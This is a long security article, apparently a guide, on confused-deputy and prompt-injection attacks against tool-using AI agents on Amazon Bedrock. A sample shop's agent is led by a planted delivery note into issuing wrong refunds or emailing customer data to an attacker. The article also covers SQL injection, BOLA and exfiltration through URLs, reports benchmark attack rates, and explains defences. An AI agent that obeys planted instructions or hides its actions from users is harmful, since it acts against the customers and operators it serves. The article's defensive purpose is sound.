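| Permission to invoke the agent | the shop's server | sending messages to this agent | No, the model hasn't generated any |
| Agent's service role | the Bedrock service, working for the agent | running the model and reading the schema | No |
| Lambda resource policy | the Bedrock service, with the agent as the source | running the whole function | No |
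| Execution role | the Lambda function | reading the orders table and fetching the payment key | Only if the shop writes a policy that restricts access to particular records |
| Payment provider's key | the shop | refunding the shop's payments | Yes, but without knowing which customer asked |

Suppose the planted delivery note works and the model puts order 2290 in the call. The server, agent, function and key are the same. Order 2290 exists, the attacker paid 45 dollars for it, and the provider has no reason to refuse. All five checks pass, as they did for the kettle, and both refunds carry the shop's authority.

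Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, trace the difficulty to a separation of four roles, each of which may belong to a different party. These are the actor that chooses an action (in the shop, the model), the user who asked for the task (the customer), the software that holds the credentials (the Lambda function) and the service that receives the request (the payment provider). An ordinary web form has fewer parties, because the customer chooses the action herself by pressing a button for a particular order. The server can check her login before it acts.

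A team of agents adds another step between the customer and the tool. On Bedrock, a supervisor agent uses an InvokeAgent permission on its own service role to hand work to a collaborator, so the collaborator's caller is another agent. In Unit 42's energy-management test, for example, the ticket tool belonged to a collaborator that the user reached through the supervisor.

### One function, one execution role

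Because one Lambda function serves up to 11 operations, its execution role needs every permission that any of them needs. In the shop, the code that handles `getOrder` only has to read a table, but it runs with permission to fetch the payment key and send email as well.

The model still can't issue a refund by calling `getOrder`, because the code for `getOrder` only reads the order. The spare permissions become dangerous if that code has a flaw that lets an attacker's argument make it do something the programmer never intended. An attacker who takes over the lookup code can then use the payment key, even though looking up an order should be one of the least harmful things the agent does.

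The shop could split the operations among several functions and give each its own role. Alternatively, the function can take on narrower credentials before it handles a request. HKU SPACE's *Implementing tenant isolation using Agents for Amazon Bedrock in a multi-tenant environment* describes this approach in software that serves many client companies, known as tenants. Before calling the agent, a Lambda function generates credentials limited to one tenant. This resembles the system call at Tymshare, since the program uses a smaller authority for the job.

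Narrower credentials need care on Lambda, which reuses its execution environments to save time. AWS's *re:Invent 2025*, a write-up of a conference talk, explains that data left over from one tenant's request can appear in the next tenant's. If the shop's code kept a customer's ID or temporary credentials in a variable that survives between requests, it could act for the wrong customer even without an attacker.

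Developers probably combine these operations because one function is less work to write and deploy, not because they have weighed the risk. Saltzer saw the same habit on Multics, an early shared operating system. He found no case in which least privilege seriously conflicted with the system's purpose, and wrote that most violations seemed to occur "in the name of short-term programming convenience".

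### What Amazon's confused deputy conditions prevent

AWS's Bedrock documentation page, *Cross-service confused deputy prevention*, defines the confused deputy problem broadly enough to cover the shop's agent. The two conditions it recommends, `aws:SourceAccount` and `aws:SourceArn`, are the ones in the resource policy above, and they address a narrower case, in which the confused deputy is one of Amazon's own services. A developer could easily conclude from the page that adding these two conditions solves the whole problem.

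Bedrock serves many AWS customers. Suppose the shop's policy let the Bedrock service run `shop-tools` and set no other conditions. Someone with a separate AWS account could create an agent there and try to connect it to the shop's function. The request would come from Bedrock, so the policy would allow it. Bedrock would then be using its permission on the shop's resource for a different customer.

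The `aws:SourceAccount` condition blocks this by requiring the request to come from the shop's account. The `aws:SourceArn` condition can also require it to come from one particular agent. If the shop has another agent that writes marketing copy, this condition stops that agent from calling the refund function. AWS rightly recommends both conditions.

These conditions can't stop the refund for order 2290, because the request does come from agent EXAMPLE01 in the shop's account. They check which agent sent the request, but the attack changes what that agent requests. Filling in the most specific ARN possible prevents confusion between cloud accounts and resources, but the model can still treat a stranger's text as an instruction.

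### Tool exposure and call authorization

An action group restricts the model to the operations that the developer listed, and the list is the same for every user. It is therefore not a privilege boundary, which would check each request against what its originator may do. The honest customer, the customer who typed her neighbour's order number and the stranger who wrote the delivery note all have access to `refundOrder` because the agent does.

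*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) draws the same distinction for other agent frameworks. It calls tool exposure "capability gating" and call authorization "per-call authorization". Mellafe Zuvic argues that a runtime that pays a refund because the request is well-formed has left the authorization decision to the model, which he regards as an "untrusted parser".

Suppose a company's internal assistant has a tool that reads salaries, which the HR department needs. The assistant's action group includes the tool, so the model can also call it for an employee in another department. Surapani and colleagues point out more generally that an operator may give an agent tools that a particular user isn't authorized to use. A developer can instruct the model to reserve the salary tool for HR, but then the model, which is the part of the system an attacker can persuade, has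 to enforce the rule.

Tool exposure still matters for security, since the model can't misuse `sendEmail` if the shop leaves it out of the action group. But the function's permission to send email stays in the execution role until someone deletes it, and a flaw in the remaining code could still use that permission. The shop therefore has to restrict the action group and the role separately.

Amazon's newer product, AgentCore, has separate features for listing tools and for deciding which calls to them may run, and AWS puts these in different rows of its migration guide. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more* (2025) introduced the policy component as a way to intercept every tool call and keep agents within set boundaries. AWS would have had little reason to add it if listing a tool already settled which calls to that tool may run.

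### What if the function checks the user?

A developer could fairly object that all this blames the action group for a job it was never supposed to do. Web applications have always had to check in their own code whether a user may perform an action, and a well-written Lambda function can do the same. After it has converted the order number and amount to the right types, the shop's refund code could run these checks:

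```python
customer = event["sessionAttributes"]["customerId"]
order = load_order(order_id)

if order.customer_id != customer:
    return refuse("Order not found.")
if not 0 < amount <= order.refundable_amount:
    return refuse("Invalid amount.")

issue_refund(order, amount)
```

The ownership check stops the refund for order 2290, and the amount check stops a 4,500-dollar refund for a kettle.

The code needs a trustworthy customer ID. AWS's *Control agent session context* explains that the application can set session attributes when it invokes the agent, so they can supply the ID without involving the model. If the developer instead makes `customerId` a parameter of `refundOrder`, the model fills it in and the check is useless.

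A session attribute isn't automatically trustworthy, though. AWS's example is a first name that the user has typed into the application. That is fine for a greeting, but if a shop obtained customer IDs the same way, a customer could enter someone else's. The server has to take the ID from the login session. The Lambda function can also set session attributes in its response, so it must never copy a tool-call argument or text from an order record into `customerId`.

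A signed token makes this arrangement stronger. The AWS Security Blog describes a design in which the application supplies a JSON Web Token, a signed statement of who the user is, and the agent passes it to the function. Before each database call, the function uses the token's details to check with Verified Permissions, an Amazon authorization service, whether the user may make the call. The function queries the table only if the service authorizes it.

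A careful function can be a privilege boundary, as the objection says, but the boundary is then in the function's code. If a developer deletes the ownership check, nothing in the action group changes and Bedrock keeps sending calls. If the shop puts the same function behind an ordinary web form, the check works there too. The developer also has to add a check for each operation the function handles, since a check on `refundOrder` doesn't protect `getOrder`.

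There is also a harder case, in which the function checks the right user and the attack still works. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* helps to show why. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines a set R of permitted pairs, each consisting of a subject and a resource that the subject may access. A confused deputy attack occurs when

(user, resource) ∉ R, but (agent, resource) ∈ R.

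The condition is that the signed-in user lacks the permission and the agent has it. In the paper's example, an employee who can't open the HR database asks an agent with administrative access for everyone's salary. The ownership check in the refund code tests the first half of this condition. Order 2290 doesn't belong to C-309, so the code rejects her request.

Suppose instead that C-309 asks the agent to email her the details of order 1182, but the planted note gets the model to put the attacker's address in the `to` argument. C-309 is allowed to read her own order, and the shop lets customers send their order details to anyone, since some need to forward an invoice to an accountant. The function checks her identity and her rights, both checks pass, and it emails the order details, including her home address, to the attacker.

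By the formal definition, this isn't a confused deputy attack, because the signed-in user had every permission involved. *DelegateGuard* (2026) does count such cases, describing an agent that holds authority derived from the user and is led to exercise it "on behalf of another party or purpose". The disagreement is over who made the request. C-309 was entitled to make it, but if the request came from the person who wrote the note, he had no right to her address and used her authority. Hardy's story fits the broader definition better, since his point was that a program used authority from one source for a purpose that belonged to another. The broader definition is also more useful to the shop, which wants to prevent the leak under either definition. The function, however, can identify only the signed-in customer, not the person who wrote the note.

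Nik Kale, an engineer who works on AI agent security, proposes checking whether the user asked for the action. In SC Media's *After the identity fix* (2026), he describes an agent that is asked to summarize a PDF but changes a customer's email address and triggers a password reset, using valid credentials throughout. Under his proposal, ordinary software creates a signed record of the user's request and the operation it calls for, and attaches the record to each tool call. The tool does not run if the operation in the record differs from the one it is about to perform.

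This would stop the password reset if the software can work out the right operation from the user's words without relying on a model that an attacker could also mislead. It wouldn't protect C-309's address. She asked for an email and the agent called `sendEmail`, so the operation matches. The attacker changed only the recipient, which Kale's check doesn't compare. The shop could stop the leak by adding a rule that `sendEmail` may write only to the customer's registered address, but then customers couldn't use it to send an invoice to their accountant.

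## What can a harmful argument do inside the tool?

Once a tool call reaches the shop's Lambda function, the harm depends on what the code does with the argument values. Three kinds of value cause trouble:

- A value that the code misreads as a command. `getOrder` builds a database query around the order number, and the attacker supplies an "order number" that changes the query.
- A well-formed value that names something the user has no right to, such as a neighbour's order.
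- A value within the user's rights that she never wanted. The customer may email her order details to anyone she likes, and a planted note gets the agent to send them to a thief.

Developers can choose from several checks, but none covers all three. In the table below, an allowlist is a fixed list of the values a tool accepts, and a parameterized query sends a value to the database separately from the query text.

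| Check | Value misread as a command | Another customer's order | Unwanted recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type and schema validation | Only if the permitted format leaves no room for a command | No | No |
| Allowlist | Yes | Only with a separate list for each customer | Only if the attacker's address isn't on the list |
| Parameterized query | Yes, for SQL | No | No |
| Ownership check in the backend | No | Yes | No |
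| Comparison with the user's intention | Sometimes | Not if the user is the attacker | Yes, if the software can tell what she wanted |

In 2025, Unit 42 produced all three kinds of harm in one application, an investment assistant it built for the test. The assistant stored several users' portfolios and transaction histories and could read web pages. Unit 42 built one version with the agent framework CrewAI and another with AutoGen, and concluded that the weaknesses came mostly from insecure design and carelessly built tools, which would cause the same problems in any framework.

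### Values that the code misreads as commands

The shop has kept its orders in DynamoDB so far. Suppose it uses an SQL database instead, which takes queries as text, and a hurried programmer wrote the lookup like this:

```python
def get_order(event):
    order_id = read_argument(event, "orderId")
    query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = '" + order_id + "'"
    return db.execute(query).fetchall()
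```

For order 1182, the query returns one order. The code pastes the value into the query before the database parses it, so the database can't distinguish the value from the SQL the programmer wrote. A value that contains SQL can therefore widen the search to every customer's orders. The action group's schema won't prevent this, because it declares `orderId` as a string and SQL is also a string.

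Unit 42's investment assistant had a tool with this fault. The researchers, acting as ordinary users, told the agent to look up transactions using a value that contained SQL, and the tool returned rows from the table of everyone's transaction history. They limited the output to 20 rows so it would fit in the model's reply.

A similar attack appears to have worked on Amazon's service. *Breaking AI Agents* (Chen and Lu, 2025), a talk at the fwd:cloudsec conference, presented attacks on Bedrock Agents that leaked information and ran tools without authorization. According to a machine-written summary of the talk (Conference Intel, 2025), the attacker first learned what the agent's tools did, then bypassed its input validation and called them directly. One call exploited an SQL injection flaw in a Lambda function connected to the agent. The speakers' abstract doesn't mention SQL injection, so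 that detail is less certain than the rest. If it is right, the flaw was in the function's code, which Amazon's customers write themselves.

Other kinds of tool have the same weakness. If the shop added a tool that fetches invoices by file name, an attacker could supply the path of a file outside the invoice folder, which is called path traversal. If a tool opened parcel-tracking pages, an attacker could give it the address of a machine on the shop's internal network. This is server-side request forgery (SSRF), and it works because the tool can reach machines that the attacker can't. A tool that pastes a value into a system command could run a second command that the attacker included in the value.

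Such faults are common in published tools. *ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, 2026) tested 273 open-source MCP servers by running their tools with hostile values that still satisfied the schema. A language model first read each tool's description, because a string may hold a file path in one tool and a web address in another. The test program then ran each tool for 60 seconds and checked for signs of a fault, such as a file opened outside the permitted folder or a hostile value accepted without an error. A test that checks only for crashes would miss most of these faults, because the tool finishes normally.

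The researchers confirmed 253 separate bugs in 118 of the servers. That total somewhat overstates the danger, since in 173 of them a tool only repeated hostile text in its output or wrote it to a log. But 64 were path traversal bugs, seven were SSRF, and three let an argument value run system commands. One server deleted files outside its workspace on the researchers' test machine.

None of the confirmed bugs was an SQL injection, though this is weak evidence that programmers have solved the problem. The researchers found SQL calls in about a fifth of the Python projects they scanned, but servers that needed a database or a password often couldn't run properly in the test. The model took no part once the runs began, so the results show what a harmful value does when it reaches the tool but not how often a model would pass one on.

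#### Repairing the code

The repair for `getOrder` is to replace the last two lines:

```python
query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = ?"
return db.execute(query, (order_id,)).fetchall()
```

The question mark is a placeholder. The database parses the query without the value and then compares the value with `id`, so it treats any SQL in the value as part of an order number and finds no matching order.

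Validation can also stop the attack if the argument's format is narrow enough. If the shop's order numbers contain only digits, the code can reject everything else. This works less well for surnames, because the apostrophe in O'Brien is legitimate but also has a meaning in SQL. An allowlist suits arguments with only a few sensible values. For example, a tool that sorts orders could accept only "date" and "price". This is useful because a placeholder can't stand for a column name.

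An ownership check doesn't make the original query safe. If the programmer adds a condition on the customer's ID to the same pasted text, the attacker's SQL can cancel that condition.

Each kind of command needs its own fix. For files, the code should work out the full path, following any links, and confirm that it is inside the permitted folder. For web addresses, the shop can allow only the sites of the carriers it uses. For system commands, the code can pass the program and its arguments as separate items, without a shell to interpret them. Some options can make even an allowed command dangerous. AWS's *CVE-2026-18733* (2026) records a related flaw in the Strands shell tool, which version 0.8.0 fixes.

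*LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* (2025), from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used security guidance, advises developers to treat the model "as any other user" and validate what it sends to backend functions. It also recommends parameterized queries for every database operation that involves a model's output. AWS's guidance on input validation for agents focuses instead on the text going into the model. It recommends filtering prompts, removing unusual characters and testing with malicious messages, all of which a developer could do without fixing the faulty query.

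#### When the argument is itself a command

Parameterized queries don't help if the model writes the whole SQL statement, because the tool receives no separate value to put in a placeholder. Some applications work this way: people question a database in plain language, and the model turns each question into SQL for a tool to run. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) describes one such chatbot, built with LangChain, a library for LLM applications. Its database account could reach every table and run any type of statement. An outsider wouldn't need to know SQL, because the model would translate a plain-language request into the damaging statement.

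Ananto and colleagues had the same difficulty deciding what to count as a bug. One tool they tested runs AppleScript, Apple's scripting language. It executed the scripts they gave it more than 2,000 times, but they recorded no violation because running scripts is its purpose. This is a fair way to test code, but a tool with no bugs can still be a poor choice for an agent that reads strangers' messages.

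When a tool accepts free-form SQL, the database's own permissions become the main limit on what a harmful query can do. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) notes that SQL needs less isolation than a general-purpose language such as Python, partly because databases let an administrator define access rights. If the tool's account can only read the orders table, the model can't delete that table, whatever SQL it writes.

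It is safer to set a read-only limit in the database than in the tool. If the tool's database account has no permission to write, an attacker who gets around the tool's own restriction still can't change anything. Trend Micro's *Pwning Agentic AI Part I* describes a flaw in `mcp/postgres`, a ready-made package that connects agents to the PostgreSQL database. The flaw let an attacker use SQL to get around the package's read-only restriction. The package still contained the flaw long after the flaw became public, and people downloaded the package more than 100,000 times. Trend Micro reported the problem to Docker in January 2026.

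### Well-formed values that name someone else's data

After the shop parameterizes its query, a customer can still ask for her neighbour's order. The order number is valid, so the database returns the row that the code requested. Security researchers call this flaw broken object level authorization (BOLA), where code looks up an object by its identifier without checking whether the person asking is allowed to access it.

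Unit 42 asked its investment assistant for a transaction by number, using a number that belonged to another user, and the tool returned the record. The request contained nothing suspicious, which makes this kind of attack hard to detect. The researchers recommended content filtering against their eight other attacks, but for this one they recommended only examining the tool for the missing check that the transaction belongs to the user.

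In January 2026, the security company Quarkslab demonstrated the problem and its repair using FailMed AI, a small medical application it had built. Patients sign in to see their records and can ask a chatbot about them. The chatbot used Claude 3 Haiku, a small model released in March 2024. Its one tool, `get_patient_medical_history`, took a patient ID from the model and returned that patient's data. The database query was parameterized and the tool required a login, but the tool never checked that the requested ID belonged to the logged-in patient.

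The researchers signed in as John Doe, patient 1, and ran four tests.

1. The model's instructions described the tool and set no limits on its use. The researchers asked for another patient's history and got it.
2. They added an instruction that the model could access only the signed-in patient's records. The same request failed.
3. They kept that instruction and sent the chatbot an HTML file about a diabetes study, with a hidden comment asking for patient 2's history. The agent retrieved the record.
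4. They changed the tool so that it compared the requested ID with the one in the login session. The hidden comment no longer worked, even with the weak instructions from the first test.

Quarkslab designed the application to fail, and a handful of attempts on an old model can't show how often a current one would give in. The last test is more useful, because the repaired tool doesn't need the model to resist. If the model asks for patient 2's record, the tool refuses. (The code printed in the post leaves out the step that converts the ID from text to a number, so it won't run as it stands.)

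Quarkslab also offers a shorter repair, which removes the patient ID from the tool's parameters. The function takes the ID from the login session, so the model has no value to fill in. This is the better choice where it fits, since a programmer can't forget a check that the tool doesn't need. The shop can't go quite that far with `getOrder`. A customer may have several orders, and the model has to specify which one she means. But the shop can let the model choose the order and take the customer's identity from the session:

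```python
def get_order(event):
    order_id = read_argument(event, "orderId")
    customer_id = event["sessionAttributes"]["customerId"]

    if not order_id.isdigit():
        return refuse("Order not found.")

    query = """SELECT id, item, price, delivered_on
               FROM orders
               WHERE id = ? AND customer_id = ?"""
    order = db.execute(query, (order_id, customer_id)).fetchone()
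    return order or refuse("Order not found.")
```

The query now finds an order only if it belongs to the signed-in customer. The function gives the same answer for another customer's order as for one that doesn't exist, so an attacker can't use it to discover valid order numbers. It also returns four named columns instead of the whole record. These exclude the delivery note, so text that a stranger planted there no longer reaches the model through this tool.

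Some applications need a more complex rule. A doctor using FailMed AI would need the records of many patients, so the tool would have to look up which patients she is treating. The code still has to decide whose records she can see, using data the model can't change.

Checking the call against the user's intention doesn't stop a dishonest customer who asks for her neighbour's order, because the model has passed on her request accurately. Long, random order numbers are harder to guess, but they can still leak through a forwarded email or a photograph of a parcel.

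The problem also occurs outside demonstrations. AI Engineer's *How we hacked YC Spring 2025 batch’s AI agents* (2025), based on a talk by Rene Brandel, describes attacks on agents built by Y Combinator start-ups. In one attack, the agent's tools exposed other users' records.

### Values within the user's rights that she never wanted

The planted note sent C-309's order details to the attacker by changing only the email's recipient, so neither a parameterized query nor an ownership check would have stopped the email.

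Unit 42 showed the same thing with web addresses. A user's request led the investment assistant to open a web page that the attacker had compromised. Text on the page made the assistant summarize the user's conversation, add the summary to the address of a page on the attacker's site, and open that address, which sent the summary to the attacker. The tool's code had no flaw like the SQL one, since the tool was built to open web pages. An ownership check would not have blocked the call either, because the conversation belonged to the user.

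To catch such a call, the software has to compare its arguments with what the user wanted. The simplest way is to get that information directly from the user instead of guessing. If the shop restricts `sendEmail` to registered addresses, it can still email a customer's accountant by adding a web page field where she enters the accountant's address. The application would pass that address to the function as a session attribute, and the function would reject any other recipient the model supplied. A planted note couldn't change the address the customer had entered, even if it changed the model's argument.

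This works when the user knows the value in advance. If she asks an agent to find a plumber and write to him, the agent has to get the address from a web page, where an attacker can also put one. The software then needs another reason to accept the address, such as a policy outside the agent that limits recipients, or a record of the page the address came from.

Checking a call against the user's intention also fails when the user is the attacker. In Unit 42's Bedrock test, the ticket's text was what the user wanted, but the company would have objected to it. Only the company's own rules, such as a maximum refund or a list of acceptable reasons, can catch a call like that.

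### How far does the comparison with SQL injection hold?

AWS's *Prompt injection security* calls prompt injection "similar to SQL injection in database applications". Amazon provides a secure database engine and leaves customers to write safe queries, and it divides responsibility for Bedrock the same way. The document recommends removing or escaping special characters and using parameterized queries, advice that would suit a database application. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C considers the comparison dangerous because it may lead developers to expect a fix that doesn't exist.

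The comparison is sound for the tool's code. In the shop, a stranger's text can mix with instructions in both the model's context and the database query. Placeholders completely solve the problem in the query, whether the value came from a web form or a model.

Parameterized queries do not protect the model from malicious instructions in its context. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025) explains that SQL has a well-defined parser, so a programmer can make a value safe by escaping the characters with special meaning. An attacker's instructions to a model can be ordinary English sentences, with no special characters to escape. In the paper's example, someone asks an agent to summarize products, and the agent reads a malicious product description and deletes a database table. Even if the application had stored and retrieved that description with parameterized queries, so that the database handled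 it only as data, the model would still have treated it as an instruction.

Filtering out known attack phrases is a poor substitute for escaping. David C points out that an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. He recommends safeguards in ordinary software that limit what the system can do, and suggests that developers estimate the risk by asking what would happen if the attacker had direct access to the tools.

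A customer who could call the repaired `getOrder` directly would see only her own orders, so manipulating the model gains her nothing. `sendEmail` with an unrestricted recipient is much more dangerous, because anyone who could call it on a customer's behalf could send that customer's data anywhere. A parameterized query makes the database treat a value as data, and an ownership check confirms that the customer may use it. Neither can establish that she chose the value, and the defenses against SQL injection include no ready-made remedy for that.

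David C also fears that prompt injection will follow the same course as SQL injection. Researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, after SQL had become a core part of many websites whose developers hadn't dealt with the risk. Better defaults came only after a decade of breaches. The 64 path traversal bugs that Ananto and colleagues found are a discouraging sign, since the fix for such bugs has existed for decades.

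The NCSC has kept to this position as agents have spread. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the centre published interim advice on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models took unsanctioned actions, and that formal guidance is still to come. DIGIT reports that the centre warned organizations against relying only on the safeguards built into models, and suggested additional technical controls where the consequences of a failure would be unacceptable. David C had gone further in December 2025, writing that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

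## Can the model, a filter or a human approval stop the call?

In the shop, the planted delivery note does no harm if the model ignores it. If the model would follow it, a filter may still catch the text, or the customer may refuse to approve the call. None of these defences changes what the tool's code is permitted to do, so a call that gets past them runs with the tool's full authority.

### How AgentDojo tests a model's resistance

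Researchers give an agent ordinary work, hide an attack in something it has to read, and check what it did. The common test, from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), simulates four workplaces, each with its own data and tools. A user task is something a person might ask for, such as paying a bill. An injection task is an attacker's goal, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. The test pairs every user task with every injection task in the same workplace.

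| Simulated workplace | User tasks | Injection tasks | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team chat) | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel booking | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

The simulated data has placeholders where an outsider could plausibly write something, such as the body of an email. For each pair, the test program fills the placeholders with the attack text and runs the agent. The agent chooses its own tool calls, which change the simulated inbox or bank account. Ordinary code then checks, for example, whether money has gone to the attacker. The researchers didn't use a second language model as the judge, because text that had fooled the agent might also fool the judge.

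AgentDojo reports three scores:

- benign utility, the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it
- utility under attack, the share of pairs in which it completes the user's task and does nothing harmful
- targeted attack success rate, the share of pairs in which the attacker reaches his goal

An attack success rate means little without the utility scores, because an agent that refuses to call any tool would score zero and be useless. A weak model can also look safe because it isn't capable enough to carry out the attacker's instructions. This may be why Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack.

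The 2024 results are now out of date. Against GPT-4o, an attack text that used the correct names of the user and the model reached its goal in 47.7% of pairs. The paper's introduction gives a figure of less than 25% for the best agents, perhaps left over from an earlier version. The rate was 92% in the Slack workplace, where the attacker controlled much of the text the tools returned. It was 0% for one travel goal, which required the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email out the user's personal data.

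A detector that scanned tool results cut the rate to about 8%, but its false alarms stopped the agent from finishing many ordinary tasks. Having the model pick its tools before it read any outside text cut the rate to 7.5%. This couldn't help in the 17% of pairs where the attack needed only the tools the user's task required, as the refund for order 2290 does.

Researchers still use AgentDojo. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts more than 900 pairs in it, and *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) reports on 13 models from six providers in the same four workplaces. But any fixed set of attacks becomes outdated. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI has dropped two of its older injection tests, including one for function calling, because recent models have saturated them.

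### How well do current models resist?

A more demanding test lets people keep trying. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with British and American government AI institutes and several model developers. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. They wrote text for a place that an outsider could control, watched what the agent did and revised it.

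In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and then gave the user a final answer that hid it. The harmful action was always related to the agent's task. In one scenario, an agent checking for urgent emails had to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The participants had an easier job than most real attackers, because they could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which tool call they had to produce. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

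Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Gray Swan also collects successful attacks into a benchmark for testing newer models. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces results from July, and OpenAI published its own results in September.

| Model | Published results | One attempt | Within 15 attempts |
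|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark | July | – | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | – | 20.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | – | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | September | – | 27.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol appears twice in the table with different rates, so the attacks or the set-up probably changed between July and September. The table therefore doesn't show that Opus 5 is four times as resistant as Astra, but both are clearly more resistant than the models they replaced.

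The September set consisted of 1,810 attacks from competitions held earlier in the year. The attackers had adapted them to older models, so the result doesn't show what the same people could do after a week of working on Astra.

An attacker who can adapt may succeed much more often. VentureBeat reports that an automated adaptive attacker succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts against Opus 4.8 in a coding environment, and in 2.09% with Anthropic's extra safeguards on. The attack success rate against the same model on the benchmark was 0.5%. The coding environment may account for some of this gap, since results vary widely with the kind of work the agent does.

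In OpenAI's internal test, which uses an automated attacker, the share of indirect attacks that the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the failure rate fell from about one attempt in 27 to one in 480. OpenAI also trained Astra against this kind of automated attacker, so the test may overstate its resistance.

Anthropic measured an attack success rate of 0% for Opus 5 across 129 test scenarios in which it used a web browser, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If each scenario counts as one random trial, this result is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3%, at 95% confidence.

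### Why a low rate per attempt still matters

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, which means that the outcome of one doesn't change the odds of the next. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is then

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For Opus 5's rate of 0.2%, this gives:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% |
| 15 | 3% |
| 100 | 18% |
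| 500 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 86% |

A delivery note costs the attacker almost nothing, and he can write one for every tracking link he finds.

Treating attempts as independent is a strong assumption, and the measurements don't fit it well. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on the older model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Starting from 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100.

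This is probably because some scenarios are easier to attack than others. If attacks always succeeded in one scenario out of 20 and never in the other 19, the average success rate would be 5% after one attempt and still 5% after 100. The rate for Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen also flattened. VentureBeat reports 17.8% on a single attempt and 78.6% by the 200th, where the formula would predict nearly 100%. With safeguards on, the rate by the 200th attempt was 57.1%. An attacker who learns from failed attempts makes the rate rise faster, because later attempts are more likely to succeed.

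The expected number of successes is n × p, whether or not the attempts are independent, so 1,000 notes with an average success rate of 0.2% lead to two bad calls on average. The competition results are consistent with this. Dziemian and colleagues found that the number of successful attacks against each model grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

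Whether two bad calls are tolerable depends on the tool. Two wrong $45 refunds are a small loss for a shop, but two emails that each contain the whole customer database would be a disaster.

### What text do Bedrock's filters inspect?

Bedrock Agents has two built-in filters. One is a pre-processing prompt that comes with every agent. According to AWS, if the developer enables it, a language model checks whether the user's input is safe to process. The developer can change the categories the model uses or write code to interpret the result.

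The other filter is a guardrail, which can look for prompt attacks. AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* defines these as "user prompts" meant to bypass the model's safety training, override the developer's instructions or extract confidential information. The developer sets the filter's strength to low, medium or high, and chooses whether it blocks an attack or only reports it.

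A prompt attack can look very much like a developer's instruction, so the guardrail has to distinguish the user's text from the developer's. For example, "You are a banking assistant" is fine from the developer but suspicious from a customer. Applications that call a model directly with the InvokeModel operation must therefore mark the user's text with tags. Without the tags, the guardrail doesn't filter prompt attacks at all.

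By default, neither filter inspects tool results. The pre-processing step covers user input, and an agent's guardrail covers the user's input and the agent's final answer, according to HKU SPACE's *Securing Amazon Bedrock Agents*, which summarizes AWS's advice. The refund for order 2290 could pass both:

1. The customer writes that her kettle arrived broken. Both filters read this and find nothing wrong.
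2. `getOrder` returns the record with the planted note. Neither filter reads it.
3. The model calls `refundOrder` for order 2290. Neither filter reads the arguments.
4. The model tells the customer that her refund is on its way. The guardrail reads this and finds nothing wrong.

To extend the coverage, HKU SPACE recommends that developers also put the user-input tags around outside data, with a different suffix for each request so that an attacker can't guess and imitate the tag.

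AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK* adds guardrail checks to Strands agents before the agent starts on a message, before a tool runs and after the tool returns. The code cancels the call if the guardrail flags an argument, and replaces a flagged result with a notice that the guardrail blocked it.

The published code sends only text values to the guardrail, so an amount that arrives as a number goes unchecked. It also submits tool results under the guardrail's output policies, whereas AWS documents the prompt-attack filter's strength as an input setting. A developer who wants to catch planted instructions should test that the filter runs on tool results.

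Since June 2026, AgentCore users have been able to apply guardrails to tool calls outside the agent's code. A guardrail can inspect the inputs of every call that goes through the gateway and the outputs of every authorized action, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026). AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* describes an alternative, an API that an application can call at any step. The API returns a score between 0 and 1 for each check, and the application's code must determine whether to block anything.

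Inspecting a tool call's arguments helps less than inspecting tool results. The planted note has to contain an instruction, which a filter may detect. The resulting argument is "2290", which looks like any other order number. A content filter could stop a call that contains a credit card number or an obvious threat, but it can't determine whose order 2290 is.

*Climbing the Hill* (2026) notes that attacks built from fixed templates are easy to filter. But adaptive attacks have easily beaten defences whose reported attack success rate was 0%, according to Dziemian and colleagues.

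### How user confirmation and return of control work

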